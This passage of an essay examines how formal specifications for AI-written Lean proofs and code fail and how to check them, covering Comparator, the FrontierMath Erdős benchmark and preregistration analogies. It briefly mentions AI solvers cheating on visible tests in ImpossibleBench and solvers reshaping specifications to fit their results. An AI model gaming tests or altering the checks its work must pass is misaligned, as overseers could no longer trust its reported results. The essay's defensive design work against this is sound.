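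Ammanamanchi and colleagues did this for Lean. One vacuous statement they describe was meant to make $N$ the smallest period of a sequence, so it required that no smaller number be a period. In Lean, the smaller numbers include 0, and shifting a sequence by 0 always leaves it unchanged. No sequence could meet the condition, so the theorem followed from the contradiction.

Mei and Douglas found a much less obvious contradiction. Their reference work lists the zeros of the Fresnel integral in one quarter of the complex plane by distance from the origin. The Lean version listed all the same zeros by real part, which is impossible. Some of the zeros have real parts as close to 0 as you like, so whichever zero you put first, another belongs before it. Every language-model judge in the comparison accepted this statement. The team found the fault by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless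 placeholder and running the proof again. The proof still compiled, so it couldn't have depended on the original conclusion.

That test requires a finished proof. Without one, the team could check only whether the statement was trivial to prove. This simpler test raised 23 alarms on the *Beyond Compilation* problems, and 10 of them were false.

Their numerical test was more reliable. It substitutes sample values into a formula and checks whether the formula holds. On the same problems it flagged 76 statements, including 35 that reviewers had already labelled wrong. Experts then found real defects in all of the other 41, mostly in the English rather than the translation. For instance, let $T_m(z)$ be the power series of a suitable function $f$, cut off after the $z^m$ term. One statement claimed that a single constant $C$ works for all $m$ and all $|z|\le1$ in

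$$\left|1-\frac{T_m(z)}{f(0)}\right|\le C|z|^{m+1}.$$

For $f(z)=e^z$ and $m=1$, $T_1(z)=1+z$ and the left side is $|z|$, so the claim becomes $|z|\le C|z|^2$, which fails for small nonzero $z$ whatever $C$ is. The Lean version accurately translated a false claim, so the judges were right to call it faithful, but the theorem was still useless.

The numerical test doesn't work for definitions, limits or infinite sums, and it can miss a failure at a point it didn't sample. It also depends on people linking each Lean definition to the right numerical function. Faulty links caused 4 of the test's 12 alarms on a set of research-level statements.

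All these searches miss a statement that is true and consistent but too weak, such as the misread lemma about $L_n$. They can also miss false statements, because a counterexample may be hard to find.

### Tests of definitions and suspiciously easy proofs

Programmers test a function by running it on inputs with known answers, and formalizers can test a definition in much the same way. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 test statements and 608 "API" statements, which are reusable basic facts about a new definition. Together they make up 36% of the collection. Lean can prove many of the tests automatically by calculation.

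The faulty definition of polynomial growth would have failed a test that the integers have polynomial growth. A definition also needs tests of what it should exclude. The faulty definition of a prime in the Goldbach example correctly accepts 2, 3 and 5, so you discover the fault only by testing 0 or 1. For the $L_n$ lemma, a one-line test at $n=16$ would have been enough, because $n^{3/2}$ is 64 but the draft's version gives 16.

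It is hard to measure how many errors such tests catch, because authors usually fix a failing definition before anyone records the error. The tests also depend on the author thinking of the right cases. Someone who forgets that Lean's natural numbers include 0 probably won't test 0, and a language model that writes both the definition and its tests can overlook the same case in both.

A theorem can be misstated even if all its definitions are right, so the maintainers also state easier versions of open problems. One conjecture is that Hadamard matrices (square grids of $1$ and $-1$ whose rows are all perpendicular) exist in every size $4k$. Mathematicians know this is true for $k\le166$, so the maintainers can state those cases and the first open one, $k=167$, alongside the full conjecture. If a prover disproves a version already known to be true, the Lean code must contain a mistake.

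Provers are also useful on the open problems. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove statements throughout the collection, and it runs on new contributions before the maintainers accept them. When it succeeds unexpectedly, a reviewer should work out what made the problem easy. The proof may use only an edge case such as $N=1$, or it may rely on a condition placed on the wrong variable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention that a formal version of Erdős 480 required $m\ne0$ instead of $n\ne0$.

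An easy proof doesn't always indicate an error, since some open problems have had little attention. A faulty statement can also require a difficult proof, as when Aletheia needed an ingenious construction to solve the wrong version of Erdős 75. But unlike language-model judges, this method becomes more useful as provers improve, because they can settle more of the faulty statements.

### Scoring a specification for code

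You can test a specification for code by giving it outputs you already know are right or wrong. A good specification accepts the right outputs and rejects the wrong ones, which you can make by altering right ones. Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research and his colleagues have proposed using this test to score specifications that language models write from a user's description. They call the task of turning what a user wants into a checkable specification "user-intent formalization".

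A program meant to sort the list 2, 1, 2 should output 1, 2, 2. The other four outputs in this table are wrong.

| Specification | 1, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | empty list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| In order, with the same values, ignoring repeats | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Strictly increasing, with the same values, ignoring repeats | rejects | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |
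| In order, with the same elements, each the same number of times | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The first specification doesn't require the output to have the same elements as the input, and it rejects only one of the four wrong outputs. The second rejects three, but a program that deletes repeated entries would satisfy it. The third also rejects the correct output. Only the last specification accepts the correct output and rejects all four wrong ones.

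The score depends on which examples are used. If the input had been 3, 1, 2, with no repeats, the third specification would have accepted the correct output. The score can also mislead when an altered output is still correct. If the task is to find any shortest route between two towns, changing the route may produce another valid answer, and a good specification would score lower for accepting it.

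In property-based testing, a programmer states a property that should hold for every input, and a tool checks it on many random ones. The programmer doesn't need to list expected outputs, but testing more random inputs can't make up for a property that is too weak. Differential testing runs two programs for the same task on the same inputs and compares their outputs, as Wang, Pradel and Liu did with AI-written patches and the developers' fixes. If both programs contain the same misunderstanding, their outputs will match.

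### Controls in the laboratory

Laboratories check assays in a similar way. A positive control is a sample that should pass, such as a drug known to block the enzyme, and a negative control is one that should fail, such as a well with no drug in it. But a compound can also pass because it glows or clumps, and a well with no drug doesn't test for that. The negative controls therefore have to include samples that could plausibly pass for the wrong reason.

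An orthogonal measurement tests the same property by a different physical method. It helps most when the two methods have different weaknesses. If a compound seems to block an enzyme in a test that uses light, a chemist can measure the amount of product with a mass spectrometer, which detects molecules by their mass, so the compound's own glow doesn't affect the result. For the A-Lab, a known disordered compound would have been a good negative control. If the software had identified it as a new ordered compound, the team would have learned before announcing any discoveries that its test couldn't distinguish ordered compounds from disordered ones.

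## Does it help if someone else writes the specification?

Automatic checks look for faults in an existing specification. Another precaution is to keep whoever produces an answer from writing, choosing or revising the test that the answer must pass.

This rule stops a solver from changing the specification to fit the result. A mathematician who can't prove a conjecture may weaken it until they can. A programmer may write the tests after the code and copy the expected results from the code's output. A medical researcher may look at the data and then make the one outcome that improved the primary outcome. None of this requires dishonesty. Weakening a lemma is ordinary mathematics, and it causes trouble only if the author announces the weaker result under the original name.

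The rule does not prevent honest mistakes. Copilot drafted the lemma about $L_n$ and AlphaProof proved it, but the exponent was still wrong. A Lean statement can also change meaning without being edited, because it refers to definitions in Mathlib and an update to the library can change them. *Formal Conjectures* therefore ties each frozen set of problems to one version of Lean and Mathlib and makes corrections only in the next set.

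### Comparing two files

The Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, has written a program that enforces the separation for theorems. According to its documentation, Lean FRO's *Comparator*, the user supplies a trusted file called Challenge, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The untrusted file, called Solution, contains the same theorem with a proof. A settings file lists the theorems to check and the axioms to allow. Comparator then does the following:

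1. It compiles the challenge and exports the result as plain data.
2. It does the same with the solution, inside a sandbox that restricts which files the solution can change. Lean can run programs while it compiles a file, so a hostile solution could otherwise do damage at this point.
3. It compares the theorem in the two exports, along with every definition the theorem uses and every definition those use. They all have to match exactly, so a theorem that is merely equivalent fails.
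4. It checks that the proof uses only the allowed axioms.
5. It runs the whole solution through Lean's kernel again and, if the user wants, through a second kernel.

Henrik Böving, who developed Comparator, explained in the thread *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025) that the user trusts the challenge completely and assumes that the solution is "arbitrarily evil". The central comparison was only 176 lines of code at that point, and checking a proof about an Erdős problem took 20 seconds on one processor core.

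The invented Goldbach proof discussed earlier used a private definition that counted 0 and 1 as primes. If the challenge uses Mathlib's definition of primes, the company's proof fails at step 3. But if someone copies the challenge statement from the company's own file, both files contain the faulty definition and the proof passes. Böving described automatically generating challenges from an AI system's output as a trap.

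Jason Rute, who started the thread, replied that many proofs never had a challenge and that many challenges will contain mistakes. He suggested handling missing challenges by restating the theorem without looking at the solution, then using the released proof to prove the restatement. This would fail for the Goldbach proof, because $8=1+7$ is not a sum of two actual primes. An independent specification can therefore still help after the proof is finished.

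Few people used the tool at first. When Rute (2025) asked the Lean community about it that December in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, Boris Alexeev said he checked his Erdős proofs by hand or with his own script, which he called "definitely easily exploitable". The team behind the AI prover Seed-Prover hadn't used Comparator either. Rute thought even a challenge extracted afterwards was useful, because it gives readers a short statement to inspect. I agree, as long as nobody describes it as independent. By November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities were using Comparator to check the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

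### 68 problems fixed in advance

Epoch AI built a benchmark on this separation. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom picked them from his website for their interest and difficulty. Fifty of the Lean statements come from *Formal Conjectures*. An autoformalization system wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one. A solver succeeds if Comparator accepts a proof of the statement or of its negation, so the people who wrote the statement didn't have to guess the answer.

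One problem had to change to fit this format. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the statement in *Formal Conjectures* leaves the number blank. The benchmark replaces that statement with three conjectures, one for each number, so the solver has nothing to fill in.

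Someone also has to decide in advance which statement counts as the problem. Where Erdős's wording allowed several questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured the spirit of the problem, usually the hardest. The earlier AlphaProof Nexus search ran on everything the community had formalized, including variants and parts of problems, without such a choice. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that its nine solved statements belong to seven problems, and they consider only four of those unambiguously resolved. Whether one of the others is resolved depends on what "density" means, and two remain open because the system settled only some parts or a variant. A reader could therefore misjudge how many problems were solved even if all nine statements are faithful to what they formalize.

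Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures and the other four resolved none. Astra also resolved a third, but Epoch had metered its spending at an older model's prices. At the real prices that solution cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it. They reported it separately, with two more solutions from extra attempts that used larger budgets or different settings.

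One of the two scored results is a disproof, which is also what a solver would produce if the formal statement were too strong. The conjecture is about graphs that are almost two-colourable, meaning that any $n$ vertices can be made two-colourable by deleting at most $f(n)$ edges. It says that such a graph can need infinitely many colours, however slowly $f(n)$ grows. The model proved that if $f(n)$ grows slowly enough, three colours always suffice. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the argument seems to work for $f(n)$ of about $\log n/\log\log n$. A disproof that covers such a wide range of growth rates is unlikely to come from an edge case in the Lean statement.

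The design's weakest point is its heavy dependence on Bloom. He runs the website, chose the problems and reviewed the new translations, so a misunderstanding of his could pass through all three steps. But he made his choices before any of the scored attempts, so they couldn't favour a solution that already existed.

### Two results checked against older statements

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, whose output coordinates are polynomials in the input coordinates. For example, $(x,y)\mapsto(x,\,y+x^2)$ has the inverse $(x,y)\mapsto(x,\,y-x^2)$, which is also polynomial. A map's Jacobian determinant, computed from its first derivatives, measures how the map scales small volumes. In this example, the determinant is 1 everywhere. The conjecture is that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant.

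In July 2026 Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found with Claude Fable. A Lean proof then confirmed it against the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the same map in another proof assistant, Isabelle. They worked independently but after the announcement, so their specification was separate but not written in advance. Having a separate or prior specification matters less for an explicit map, because you could refute the conjecture with ordinary algebra, by computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place.

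The older statement mattered more for the Hopf problem. The problem is whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which is roughly a way to label the points of each small region with three complex numbers so that the labels of overlapping regions fit together well. In August 2026 Alpöge announced that it does. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that the paper, written with Claude, was nearly 100 pages long and that the Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". An influential 1996 paper had claimed that no such structure exists, so readers had good reason to ask whether Alpöge meant "complex structure" in the usual sense.

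Alexeev, by then at OpenAI, proved the existing *Formal Conjectures* statement in Lean. The construction came from Anthropic, the formal proof from someone at OpenAI, and the specification from a collection that Google DeepMind maintains, so nobody who wanted the construction to work had chosen the definition it had to meet. Abouzaid cautioned that mathematicians had only begun to connect Alpöge's proof to the formal one. The *6-sphere* entry in nLab, an online reference work, describes the Lean verification only as a claim.

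People have also relied on older statements for the Navier–Stokes result and for Erdős 124, whose statement turned out to have an extra hypothesis. The statement of Erdős 707 had a more serious fault. A Sidon set is one in which no difference between two members occurs twice. The problem is whether every finite Sidon set is contained in a finite perfect difference set, one whose differences give every nonzero remainder modulo some number $v$ exactly once. For example, {0, 1, 3} is a perfect difference set modulo 7.

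Alexeev and Dustin Mixon found a counterexample to *Erdos 707* in 2025. They didn't know Lean, so they had ChatGPT write a formal proof thousands of lines long. People in a discussion started by Xu (2025) noted that the existing Lean statement was the pair's protection against proving the wrong theorem. But that statement was "incorrect for a subtle reason", because it allowed $v=0$.

In Lean, arithmetic modulo 0 is ordinary integer arithmetic, so the larger set can be infinite. You can then extend any finite Sidon set by adding a pair of very distant numbers for each missing difference. The answer to the Lean version is therefore "yes", although the answer to Erdős's question is "no". Since the faulty statement can't be disproved, a solver who had to use it unchanged would have got stuck, which is a nuisance but safer than a false acceptance.

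### Older versions of the rule

Other sciences adopted the same separation long before AI systems wrote proofs. In preregistration, researchers publish a dated plan that names the main outcome and the analysis before they see any data. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on each of five unrelated outcomes. If the researchers can pick the best outcome afterwards, their chance of a false success is

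$$1-0.95^5\approx 23\%,$$

and if they have to name one in advance, it stays at 5%.

For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper whatever the result. In psychology, registered reports support their main hypothesis far less often than ordinary papers do. Researchers changing what they test after seeing the results can explain only part of that gap, because ordinary journals are also more likely to reject negative results. Researchers may also save their riskier hypotheses for registered reports.

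Many clinical trials have a committee that decides whether each event counts as, say, a heart attack, without knowing which treatment the patient received. This seems to help little if the treating doctors don't know either, since the doctors' verdicts usually lead to much the same result. It should help more when the doctors do know.

CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures that began in 1994, withholds the answers instead. Laboratories give the organizers structures they haven't yet published, the competing teams receive only each protein's amino acid sequence, and independent assessors score the predictions. When Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin in 2020, the result was convincing largely because the team couldn't have fitted its system to those structures. Hiding software tests works similarly, and it nearly eliminated cheating in *ImpossibleBench*.

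### Do separate authors make separate mistakes?

Because one author can misread a question, several could write the specification and compare their versions. Engineers tried a similar approach called N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are unrelated, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

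In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 27 programmers from two universities each wrote a missile-interception program from the same specification without communicating, and each version was run on a million tests. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than independence predicts. Knight and Leveson reject independence at the 99% confidence level, in a passage Ganssle quotes on his blog.

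Even a moderate overlap in failures removes most of the benefit. If each version is wrong on 1,000 inputs in a million, and every version fails on the same 500 of them, the majority will be wrong on about 500 inputs, instead of three if failures were independent. Voting would still halve the errors of a single version. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* also cites later work by Hatton that found useful gains without independence.

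All 27 programmers worked from one specification, so the experiment tested separately written programs rather than separate specifications. But the causes of their shared failures also apply to specifications. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes those failures partly to programmers interpreting ambiguous requirements in the same way. Similarly, two formalizers who both forget that Lean's natural numbers include 0 will write matching statements with the same fault.

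### Can two AI models count as two authors?

Having a second copy of the same model write the specification may be enough to keep the solver from distorting it. The copy must write the specification before the solver starts, see none of the solver's attempts, and earn no reward when the solver succeeds. It then has little incentive to make the problem easy.

A second copy of the same model is much less useful for catching misreadings, because it learned its conventions from the same data. Models from different companies are better. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap most between models that share a developer or a base architecture. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

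*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while the typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If $n$ forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation $r$, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. For the three models, that is about 1.2. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1.

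These figures probably exaggerate the problem for formal statements. An unlikely outcome makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction, even if they understood the question, but formalizers don't face that kind of chance. *Beyond Compilation* gives more direct evidence, since Gemini caught roughly a quarter of the wrong translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. I would count models from two companies as more than one author but far less than two independent ones, and I wouldn't let their agreement replace a human reading of an important theorem.

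### When there is nothing to write in advance

Much of science has no specification to fix in advance, because researchers find the question and the answer together. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that for him "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". A rule that the solver may never write a statement would forbid most of that work. Outsiders also can't easily write a formal statement in a field that Mathlib doesn't cover. *FrontierMath Erdős* leaves out any problem that would need more than short extra definitions.

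It makes more sense to apply the rule when someone announces a result. A solver can still invent its own lemmas while proving a theorem that someone else has stated. If the theorem is new, another person can restate it afterwards, as Rute suggested. In a laboratory, researchers can explore one set of samples freely, then fix the assay and its threshold before testing new samples. Restating a theorem afterwards protects less than stating it beforehand, because the person restating it already knows what the solver proved and may describe that instead of the question people had.

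An independent author may also miss edge cases and unwritten conventions that the solver has learned from months of work on the problem. The person who posed the question is often the best choice, as with Green and his list, or Jaffe and the Yang–Mills problem. If that person isn't available, the solver can explain the conventions, but someone else should decide what the specification says.

### A workable division of labour

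These examples suggest a protocol for a theorem that matters:

| Stage | Who is responsible | What they log |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Two people who know the subject and won't attempt the problem, working separately | The source, both drafts, and how they settled any differences |
| Attack | Reviewers and automatic provers | Each fault they found and each correction |
| Freeze | Someone outside the solving team | The date, the exact file, and the versions of Lean and Mathlib |
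| Solve | The solver, who can edit only the proof files | Every attempt, including failures, with its cost |
| Check | An outsider using a clean machine | The axioms, the kernels, and the result of the comparison |
| Amend | The original writers, after a public report of a fault | The old version, the reason, and whether they had seen a solution |

Two benchmarks already do part of this. *lean eval*, the guide to the Lean FRO's benchmark, tells solvers to edit only the submission file and any helper files they add, not the challenge, the settings or the file that connects them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists Epoch's official runs, its other attempts and outside solutions separately. It reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and without the separate lists a reader might mistake that total for a model's score.

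Amendments to the specification need the most care. The solver is often the first to notice a fault and should be able to report it, but a solver who is stuck also has a reason to call the question defective. The writers should therefore decide on the change, preferably before they see any proof of the new version. They should give the corrected statement a new version number and let every solver try again. Earlier results keep the old number, so nobody can quietly count a success on one version as a success on the other.

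The same division works for code if the maintainers hold back some of the tests, and for an assay if another group sets the threshold and the controls before the first measurement. It would be excessive for a lemma proved in half an hour and used the next day, since the next proof will probably expose a fault. It is worth the effort for a final theorem, a benchmark that companies will quote, or a trial that decides whether patients get a drug.
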